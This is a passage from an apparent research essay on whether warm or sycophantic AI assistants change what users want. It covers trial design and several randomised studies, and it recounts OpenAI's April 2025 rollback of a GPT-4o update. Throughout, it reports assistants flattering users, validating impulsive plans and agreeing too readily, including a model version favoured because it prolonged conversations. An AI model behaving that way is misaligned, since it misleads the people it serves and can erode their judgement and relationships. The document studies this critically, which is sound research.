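Suppose 54% of the warm group return the next day, compared with 50% of the plain group. If people in the plain group would also return at 54% when switched to the warm assistant, its immediate appeal explains the whole gap. If they would still return at 50%, the two months of prior use explain it. The company would see the same four-point gap in both cases. Equal return rates would be just as ambiguous, since an initial dislike of warmth could be offset by a liking that developed over the two months.

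People don't always use a product more because they like it more, either. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that when a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first and only later give up on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in A/B tests, but it had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

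OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

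Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which measures thumbs up and down, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI writes that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. It released the model on the strength of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts.

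The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

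Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported the same events in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that engineers had produced many candidate versions, and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found that it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. After the public complaints, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which the newspaper describes as sycophantic too.

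OpenAI mentions usage patterns but not return rates specifically, so the claim about return rates comes only from the four employees. The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Neither account gives how much return rates improved, how many users were in the test, or how long it ran.

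If the employees are right, HH won on the measure that companies care about most, but that doesn't show whether it changed what anyone wanted. People may have enjoyed flattery from the first day, or they may have come to like it more during the test. The complaints after the release don't show which happened, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and because a person can enjoy one flattering reply but find a weekend of them tiresome.

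### Choosing one behaviour and varying it

A trial that tests for shaping has to vary only one behaviour. The April update combined several changes, so even a perfect experiment on HH could not have shown which change users were responding to.

If the researchers choose to vary warmth, the warm assistant should give the same advice as the plain one, as accurately and at the same length. Length matters because friendly remarks add words, and people may assume a longer reply is more careful. The researchers also need to keep the rest of the tone fixed, including how formal or funny the assistant is. How often the assistant agrees with users is harder to keep fixed, because an assistant trained or told to be friendly may also correct people less often.

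Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check that the two versions differ in warmth but not in accuracy or willingness to contradict a mistaken user. They run both versions on a few hundred test prompts and ask raters to score the replies on all three, without telling them which version produced each reply. If the warm version also contradicts fewer mistakes, the experiment would test warmth and agreement together, and the researchers would have to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

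The simplest way to vary warmth is with a system prompt, which works on almost any commercial model. But a user can ask the assistant to drop the friendly manner, the prompt's effect may fade in a long conversation, and nobody knows how much warmer "very warm" is than "warm". *Activation steering* gives finer control. Researchers commonly record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for warm replies and for cold ones. They subtract the cold average from the warm one and add a multiple of the result to the model's activations as it writes. A larger multiple makes the model warmer, and a negative one makes it colder. Kirk and colleagues used steering in their trial. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers need a model whose weights are public. Too large a multiple also produces garbled text.

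Whichever method they use, the researchers should keep the same model version for the whole trial. An unannounced update in week four would change the treatment halfway through.

### Who gets which assistant, and for how long

The researchers should randomise people, not chats. If each chat were randomised separately, everyone would get a mixture of the warm and plain versions, and the two groups would have the same history. Randomising browsers causes a milder form of this problem, because websites recognise a browser by a small file called a cookie, and one person may have several. In simulations based on real advertising tests, Facebook (2016) found that an advertiser who randomised cookies would need two to three times as many people to get the same statistical power as one who randomised people. Assistants usually have user accounts, which make it easier to keep each person in one group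 across devices.

The researchers also have to decide on a dose. They might ask everyone to bring at least five tasks a week to the assigned assistant and let them use it freely beyond that. The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the warm assistant with everyone assigned to the plain one, however much they used it. Comparing only the heavy users in each group would undo the randomisation, because the assistant's manner affects who becomes a heavy user. To learn about the effect of dose, researchers can randomise it too, for example by giving a third group a half-strength version.

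Many companies run experiments for only days or weeks. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) notes that they call an experiment "long-run" once its result is statistically significant, whether or not people's behaviour has settled. Eight weeks is a reasonable length for a first trial of an assistant's warmth, but there is no established figure. Beginners make the best participants because habits seem to settle early in the WildChat data.

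### Measuring the change

Everyone should take the same choice test before the trial starts, using their own tasks. This shows whether the groups began alike, makes the final estimate more precise, and lets researchers see whether people who disliked warmth at the start respond differently. But asking people to choose can itself create or strengthen a preference. To check for this, researchers can instead give the first test to only a random half of each group and see whether that half chooses differently from the other half at the end.

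After eight weeks, everyone switches to the same assistant. A neutral third version is safest, because if everyone got the plain assistant, only the warm group would have to adjust to something new. A few days after the switch, everyone takes the choice test again. They first complete a task with each style, so that nobody is choosing between a familiar style and an unknown one. They then pick the style that will handle their next ten tasks, so their choice has consequences. The test replies should come from a different model than the trial used, because otherwise people may recognise their old assistant and pick it for its familiar phrases.

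| When | Warm group | Plain group | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Neutral assistant | Neutral assistant | First choice test, expectations, past use of AI |
| Weeks 1 to 8 | Warm assistant | Plain assistant | Use, ratings, use of other assistants, dropouts |
| Week 9 | Neutral assistant | Neutral assistant | Second choice test, expectations |
| Weeks 10 to 16 | Neutral assistant | Neutral assistant | Use, dropouts |
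| Week 17 | Neutral assistant | Neutral assistant | Third choice test, expectations |

Suppose that in week 9, 61% of the warm group and 53% of the plain group choose the warm style. The estimated shaping effect is 61 − 53 = 8 percentage points. With 1,530 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 11.5 points.

The eight points are a net figure. They might mean that eight people in a hundred moved towards warmth, or that twenty moved towards it and twelve moved away. They also don't show which assistant caused the difference. If 57% of each group chose warmth in week 0, the warm group has risen by four points and the plain group has fallen by four. This could mean that each assistant moved people towards its own style. It could also mean that the plain assistant changed nobody, and that liking for warmth was falling by four points everywhere while eight weeks of the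 warm assistant raised it by eight. A third group that kept using its usual assistant would help to separate these explanations.

The week 17 measurement shows whether the effect has lasted. If an eight-point gap has shrunk to one, that would support the sceptic's view that early choices about character fade. If the gap is still seven points after participants have spent two months on the same neutral assistant, it is much harder to dismiss as a passing mood.

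### The post-period method

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), researchers at Google, worked out the core of this design for search advertising in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to measure how people learn from the ads they see. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which they call ads blindness, while people who see good ads become more willing to click. In a running A/B test, the direct effect of showing different ads was so large that it hid this learning. The direct effect also shifted with the seasons and with other changes to the system, and the researchers found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

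Their solution was to add a *post-period*. The experiment has three stages, with the same users in the same groups throughout:

1. In the pre-period both groups get identical treatment. Any difference between them would point to a fault in the randomisation.
2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group gets the changed ads and the other doesn't.
3. In the post-period both groups get identical treatment again.

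In the last stage, the post-period, all users are under the same condition, so any difference between the groups must come from what they experienced before. In the notation above, this difference measures Y(W, P) − Y(P, P).

With this design, researchers learn nothing until the treatment has ended. To follow users' learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment with the changed ads and picked a new random set of users for it every day. These users had seen ordinary ads on almost all other days. Comparing them with the people who had been seeing the changed ads for weeks gives Y(W, W) − Y(P, W) on each day of the trial. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a related design in which some users start the treatment later than others. In a trial of warmth, one group might have the warm assistant for all eight weeks and another might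 switch to it after week four. Any difference between the groups in week five, when both have the warm assistant, shows the effect of the extra four weeks.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled, along a roughly exponential curve with the same learning rate for all ten. The speed of such a change affects how long a trial needs to run. By the end of an eight-week trial, an effect that covers half of its remaining distance every 3 weeks will have reached 84% of its final size, while one that takes 13 weeks to cover half will have reached only 35%.

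A short A/B test could suggest that showing more ads would make more money, but the long studies showed that users learned to avoid ads, so Google cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues also checked that they weren't measuring a fault in their own system. They found that larger treatments produced larger learned effects, and that the quality of the ads people had seen predicted how their behaviour changed.

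An assistant's manner may be harder to study than advertising. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model than changes to the number and quality of ads, and an assistant's warmth is more like an interface than a number of ads. What people do in a post-period may also reflect habit as well as taste, so a post-period works best with a choice test.

OpenAI's rollback on 28 April accidentally created the conditions for a post-period. The HH testers and the control group were using the same version again, but the testers had spent longer with HH. Comparing the two groups over the following weeks could have shown whether the extra exposure had any lasting effect, although the weekend when everyone had HH would have made the result slightly less clear. Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the newspaper's report mentions such a comparison.

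### How many people a trial needs

A trial's *power* is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that if there were no effect, a difference in either direction would pass the test only 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

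where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the warm style, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Shares to tell apart | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 53% and 61% | 8 points | about 600 |
| 55% and 60% | 5 points | about 1,530 |
| 55% and 57% | 2 points | about 9,670 |

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. These figures count only people who finish, so if a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, a trial that needs 1,530 per group has to recruit about 1,910 per group.

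If a small trial finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that the assistant doesn't shape what users want. With 1,530 people per group and a measured difference of one point, the confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. That range includes a four-point shift in demand, which could matter a good deal to a company. Researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect they would care about, and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

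The first choice test reduces the number of people the trial needs. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that when the same users stay in an experiment throughout, adjusting for their earlier behaviour can narrow the confidence interval. With a linear adjustment, the number of people needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between a person's earlier and later responses. If the correlation is 0.5, the number falls by a quarter, from 1,530 to about 1,150 per group.

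Asking each person to make several choices also helps, but an extra choice from the same person adds less information than a choice from a new person. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, four choices by one person carry as much information as 1.6 choices by different people. An analysis that treats every choice as if it came from a different person will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

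Testing whether shaping is stronger among some people, such as the lonely, takes a much bigger trial. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects in two halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall, or roughly 6,100 per group.

### What can go wrong

**Novelty.** People pay attention to anything new, and the attention wears off. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were clicking because they expected the old button and were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

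Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has been exposed will often reveal a novelty effect, but only the keenest users reach the higher counts, so a trend may come from a change in which users are being measured. Novelty can also hide shaping, because the warm style is new to the plain group in the final choice test, and some of them may pick it for that reason, which narrows the gap between the groups. Letting everyone use both styles for several days before choosing reduces the problem.

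**Dropout.** People who dislike their assistant are more likely to leave, which can bias the result even when the dropout rates are equal. Suppose one group uses a warm assistant and the other a plain one. Each has 1,000 people, of whom 530 prefer warmth and 470 prefer plainness, and nobody's taste changes. If a fifth of those who prefer plainness leave the warm group and a fifth of those who prefer warmth leave the plain group, the dropout rates are similar, at 9.4% and 10.6%. But among those who remain, 58.5% of the warm group and 47.4% of the plain group choose warmth, so the researchers would report an effect of 11 points even though nobody's taste changed.

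Researchers can detect this from the first choice test, because the people who left one group will have chosen differently at the start from those who left the other. Paying people to take the final test, even if they stopped using the assistant weeks ago, is better still. For those they can't reach, researchers can calculate the worst case, in which everyone missing from the warm group would have chosen plain and everyone missing from the plain group would have chosen warm. In that case, the eight-point effect in the example would fall to 2.6 points if 5% of each group were missing, and to −2.8 points if 10% were.

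Participants can also use other chatbots, and many of the users Zou surveyed already rely on several. Someone in the plain group who misses warmth can get it elsewhere. If half of everyone's chats happen outside the trial and the effect is proportional to exposure, an eight-point effect will look like four points, and the trial will need about four times as many people to detect it. Researchers can measure how much the two groups' experiences differed by regularly asking participants about other assistants, or by using screen-time records that participants agree to share. They should still keep people who used other assistants in the main analysis, since dropping them would reintroduce selection bias.

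A participant who notices that their assistant is unusually affectionate, and is then asked to choose between an affectionate style and a plain one, can guess the hypothesis. They may then pick the answer they think the researchers want, or avoid it. The researchers can hide the question among other choices, such as short or long replies and lists or paragraphs, and ask at the end what participants thought the study was testing. If many of them name warmth, and name it more often in one group than the other, the result is in doubt. It also helps to give the choice real consequences, because people are less likely to choose an assistant they dislike just to please a researcher if they then have to do ten tasks with it.

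**Simulated users.** Recruiting thousands of people for months is expensive, so some researchers use language models to play users instead. A model gets a short description of a person, such as "a 30-year-old man", talks to one version of an assistant and then answers questions about it. Researchers can use the same description in both groups, so the groups appear to contain identical people.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that the simulated people don't stay identical. A language model uses the conversation to fill in whatever the description leaves out. If a health coach talks to the 30-year-old man in technical terms, the model may play him as a serious athlete. If the coach keeps to generalities, the model may play him as someone who seldom exercises. The two groups then contain different people because of the treatment itself.

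To detect this, Lin and colleagues used *negative controls*, questions whose answers the treatment could not change in a real person. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a book or film with an assistant told to speak well or badly of it, and then stated their race, citizenship and politics. For each description, the researchers measured the distance between the two conditions by adding up the differences in the share giving each answer and halving the total. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other said they lived alone, for example, the distance would be 0.15. With small samples, some distance is expected by chance even when nothing has changed.

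Lin and colleagues found substantial drift in most of the six models they tested, though the two smallest and oldest showed very little when the conversation was about films. Adding detail to the descriptions often reduced the drift, but the result depended on which details were added. In a survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status made the drift worse for several models, and questions closely tied to the topic then reduced it. GPT-OSS-20B barely improved in the conversations about books and films. The estimated effects also changed as the descriptions grew longer, then levelled off, but Lin and colleagues caution that levelling off doesn't guarantee the bias has gone.

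In an experiment with simulated users, selection can look like shaping. A simulated user who receives affectionate replies may turn into the kind of person who seeks them out, and then choose the warm style in the final test. To check for this, researchers could ask the simulated users how many close friends they had a year ago, or what they wanted from an assistant before the trial began, and treat any difference between the groups as a warning. Simulated users are still useful for finding out whether a warm prompt also makes replies longer or less accurate, but they can't show that people's tastes change unless someone has already shown that real users change in the same way.

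## What randomised experiments have found

Several research teams have run randomised trials of warm or agreeable assistants, lasting from a few minutes to four weeks. In the largest, people who had used a warm assistant for a month reported a greater likelihood of seeking company from AI than people who had used a cold one, which is some evidence that assistants shape what users want. But none of the trials described here ran a common choice test, so they don't show whether using a warm assistant makes people choose warm assistants.

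### A month with a warm or cold assistant

Kirk and colleagues ran that trial with British adults between April and June 2025. They steered Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warmest), with 0 left unsteered. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength increased, with little loss of coherence. The steering also held when simulated users asked the model to change its manner, whereas models that got their manner from a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

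Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 began the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one strength, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of them finished the trial.

Most of the results compare the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm models led by 11 points after the first conversation and by 4 after the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold models more engaging. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage, with an average gap of 0.2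 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3).

So how much people like an assistant changes with use, and they can come to like one they found dull on the first day. A company that chose between models on first impressions would overrate the warm one. But the warm models were still rated higher after a month, so these ratings are no evidence that people would have switched to a cold one.

### Wanting more of it

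Kirk and colleagues measured wanting as well as liking. At the end of the month, people rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 ("I will never do this") to 100 ("I will certainly do this"). Those who had used a warm model scored 5.83 points higher than those who had used a cold one, after adjustment for their pre-trial answers (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Talking about emotional topics rather than policy raised scores slightly more, by 7.50 points.

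Random assignment rules out selection, but some of the gap may not reflect a lasting change in what people want. People answered in the same session as their last conversation with the assigned model, so the comparison, like an ordinary A/B test, mixes the model's appeal at that moment with the effect of past use. Someone who had just had a pleasant chat might well imagine having more like it. The gap also does not show whether warm models raised interest in companionship or cold ones lowered it.

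The second measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations had ended. People with warm models scored 6.04 points higher. Sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with warmer models, while the feeling of being understood by the AI declined. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that wanting and liking diverged. Liking and sadness both rose for about 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 23% became sadder about stopping while liking the model less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one.

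The 23% figure may overstate how common dependency is. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good and a month of paid work was also ending, so some people may have been reacting to the end of the study. This can't easily explain the difference between the randomised groups, since the study ended for everyone.

When the trial ended, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last chat to say goodbye, which 44% accepted. Pay was fixed, so accepting meant giving up time for no extra money. The acceptance rate was highest with moderately warm models, but it was also raised at the coldest setting (−1), and the warm and cold models did not differ reliably overall. At −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

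### More warmth is not always more appealing

Most of these effects did not keep growing with warmth. Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the model's displays of emotion and claims of a life of its own put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about as high for relationship-seeking as Llama did at +0.28, so commercial assistants were closer to the most appealing level than to either extreme. A trial that tested only −1 and +1 would have missed the peak, and might have led researchers to conclude that warmth hardly matters.

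The steering made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy benchmark rose from 36.9% at a steering value of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm assistants were probably also more agreeable, so we can't tell from the results whether people were responding to the warmth or the agreeableness.

One of the largest effects was on how people saw the AI. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", users of warm models placed theirs 14.48 points closer to "friend", though the average answer was still on the tool side. The shift was present after the first week and did not grow, so longer use doesn't always increase an effect.

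Some beliefs about AI in general also changed. Users of warm models were 11.01 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious, and 4.93 points more inclined to believe that they are conscious. These results bear more directly than ratings of a single chatbot on MacAskill and Davidson's idea that people form their expectations of AI from the assistants they encounter. But their argument also depends on what people think an assistant ought to do. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe their ideal assistant and to say whether it is acceptable for AI to express emotions. The paper describes these only as pre-treatment measures. Asking the same questions again at the end would have directly tested the effect on ideals and norms.

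### One conversation and a month of them

A separate study gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single session with a model at one of the five strengths. After a month with no further conversations in the study, those who had talked to a warm model scored 1.29 points higher on interest in AI companionship and 0.88 points higher on belief that AI is actually conscious. Neither difference was statistically significant.

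Participants were randomly assigned a model within each study, but they were not randomly assigned to the month-long study or the short one, so a direct comparison of the two groups is weaker evidence. Two results that Kirk and colleagues report rely on this comparison. Interest in companionship was higher after a month of use than after one session, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high.

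The groups also answered the survey at different times. The month-long group answered immediately after their last conversation, while the others answered weeks after their only one. A single conversation may have had no effect, or an effect that faded before the survey. The researchers did not survey the month-long group again after four weeks without the model, so nobody yet knows how long the 5.83-point effect lasts.

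Other results from the month were close to zero. Warm and cold models left people with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and similar social health. Memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model, although they clearly noticed it. People rated whether the AI remembered their earlier chats at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

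In longer trials, participants in every group often change. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, reported that participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful over time, by a similar amount in each experimental group. A researcher who followed only the people with a personalised chatbot might have credited personalisation for a change that came with repeated use, or with taking part in a study.

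### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of people seeking personal advice, with 3,075 participants in the United States. The researchers defined sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. They compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both assistants had the same instructions on tone and format. This design separates agreement from warmth better than Kirk and colleagues' steering does.

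In the first study, 228 people said what kinds of support they wanted. They considered care and validation much more important from a close friend or relative than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. Those with the sycophantic one felt more cared for and more validated, but no better informed. In the third study, of 592 people, participants who had one conversation with the sycophantic assistant then expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). The *d* values give the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

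The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do some harm. Each week they rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their AI and to people close to them. On average they were more inclined to turn to people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

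This is evidence of shaping, because people were randomly assigned their assistant and the groups ended up differing in how much they said they wanted AI advice. But the weekly question was about the person's assigned chatbot, so people may have wanted to return to one agreeable chatbot without wanting chatbots in general to agree with them. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, as it would if people simply liked the sycophantic assistant from the start. Giving everyone the same assistant afterwards would have shown how much of the difference came from the three weeks of use.

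Other outcomes are harder to attribute to immediate appeal. People felt more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the feeling declined over time, and fastest with the warmest models. The trials used different models, topics and versions of friendliness, and neither shows why their results differ. People with the sycophantic assistant also became less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Fondness for the chatbot can't directly account for this, because the question was about other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI that is always understanding raises the standard people set for their friends.

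The sycophantic and neutral groups were similar on many other measures. They spent about the same amount of time with others, felt about equally understood by them, and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility. The sycophantic group also did not rate themselves higher compared with the average person. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more.

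### What 54.6% can and can't mean

In the fifth study, 500 people who had not been through the three weeks had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, labelled only Model A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The order in which people tried the assistants made no difference.

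This is a better measure of preference than a rating, since people had tried every option and didn't know which was which. But the researchers had not varied people's earlier experience with chatbots, so the 54.6% measures a preference that people brought to the study, which years of using commercial chatbots may have helped to form.

Ibrahim and colleagues had nearly all the parts of a common choice test, but the main paper doesn't report offering the blind choice to the people who had completed the three weeks. Kirk and colleagues' paper reports no such test either. The test would also have needed more people, because with four equal groups of about 340, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 11 percentage points and could easily miss one of 5.

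### How much agreement people want

Other experiments measure how appealing users find agreement after a single session. Their results appear contradictory because the researchers compared the agreeable assistant with different alternatives.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read an AI's reply to an imagined conflict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. In both, people who got the sycophantic version rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to return to it for similar questions. In the second experiment, they also felt more in the right, by about one point out of seven, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

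Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to return to the AI they had just used. That intention is a kind of wanting, but a person can want to return to a flattering adviser because they already liked flattery before using it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in two studies. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In the first study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People in the policy discussions rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, giving it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But they did not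 rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default.

The default version agreed with users 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral. Increasing agreement beyond that produced no measurable gain. People had about the same number of exchanges with all four versions and wrote final emails of similar quality. The prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked being contradicted or the objective version's tone.

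In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give to a stranger (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). For some of the decisions, people first talked to an AI with ordinary or increased sycophancy. After each chat, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the choices could have real consequences.

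The extra sycophancy did not raise demand. If anything, people were less keen to use the more sycophantic chatbot again, although that result was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence was stronger that they found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot wasn't neutral, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the way the user was already leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

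People tend to prefer an agreeable assistant to one that corrects them or stays neutral, but they don't tend to prefer an extremely agreeable assistant to an ordinary one. The effect of increasing an assistant's warmth follows a similar pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level people like best. Single-session experiments can't show whether developers found that level or users got used to it.

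Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow a small test of shaping. Participants used both styles of chatbot in random order, so by the fourth decision some had, by chance, used the more sycophantic one more often than others had. Researchers could compare how people with more and less of this exposure responded to the next chatbot. The differences in exposure would be only a few minutes, however, so a null result would be weak evidence about the effects of a month of use.

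### Choosing AI over a person

Shi and colleagues report a larger change in what people say they would choose, from a 28-day trial that OpenAI and researchers at MIT ran together. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing, and to text or one of two voices. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, in a separate question, whether they would choose a human.

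| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The difference between the topic groups is more informative than these overall changes, because news about AI or a month of daily reminders would have affected every group. Talking to ChatGPT about their lives for a month made people more willing to confide in it, but talking to it about work or trivia did not.

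Before the trial, however, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI. With groups of roughly equal size, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. The gap may have arisen because only about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis after dropouts and exclusions for missed tasks or light use. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the group that had to do so. The effect of personal topics remained large after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choices, but this adjustment can't correct for unmeasured differences.

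The trial also varied what people talked about, not the assistant's character. It shows that using AI for a particular purpose can change whether people want to use it for that purpose. People were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often, or if they had shared more of their problems. But users who express more feelings to a chatbot will get more validation back, so the correlation with validation can't show that validation caused the change.

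In Shi and colleagues' five-minute experiments, people who had asked for an AI and got one found it more empathic than people who had asked for a human and got an AI. But when the researchers had a language model score the AI's messages for empathy, the scores were the same in both groups. People's prior preferences affected how they experienced the same behaviour, so ratings from people who chose their own assistant will exaggerate its general appeal.

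### Small effects, self-report, paid participants and older models

Weeks of exposure mostly have small effects on what people want. Kirk and colleagues found an effect of 5.83 points and Ibrahim and colleagues found one of 0.37 points, each about 6% of its scale. A random person from Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic group would have a smaller gap between AI and close others than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The OpenAI and MIT trial found a larger difference, nearly 13 points between personal and non-personal topics, but the topic caused it.

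Small effects could add up over years, but there is little sign of that so far. The shift from tool to friend stopped growing after a week, and the shift towards seeking advice from AI came early and held steady. Naveed and Fain's differences for the objective version are larger, at half a point or more out of five, but they reflect immediate reactions. Their study also had only about 50 people per version in the policy discussions, so it could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point between the default and the sycophantic versions. The drop in demand that Conlon and Schwardmann found is too uncertain to be strong evidence either way.

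Several of these experiments relied on self-report. Kirk and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, as did Cheng and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues used stated inclinations and a stated choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the people who said they would confide in an AI went on to do so. The few measures with real consequences give less support to the idea that friendlier behaviour creates demand. People said goodbye to warm and cold models about equally often, they did not ask for more of the sycophantic chatbot when the choice had real consequences, and sycophancy did not lengthen the conversations in Naveed and Fain's studies. However, none of these measures shows which assistant people use a month later.

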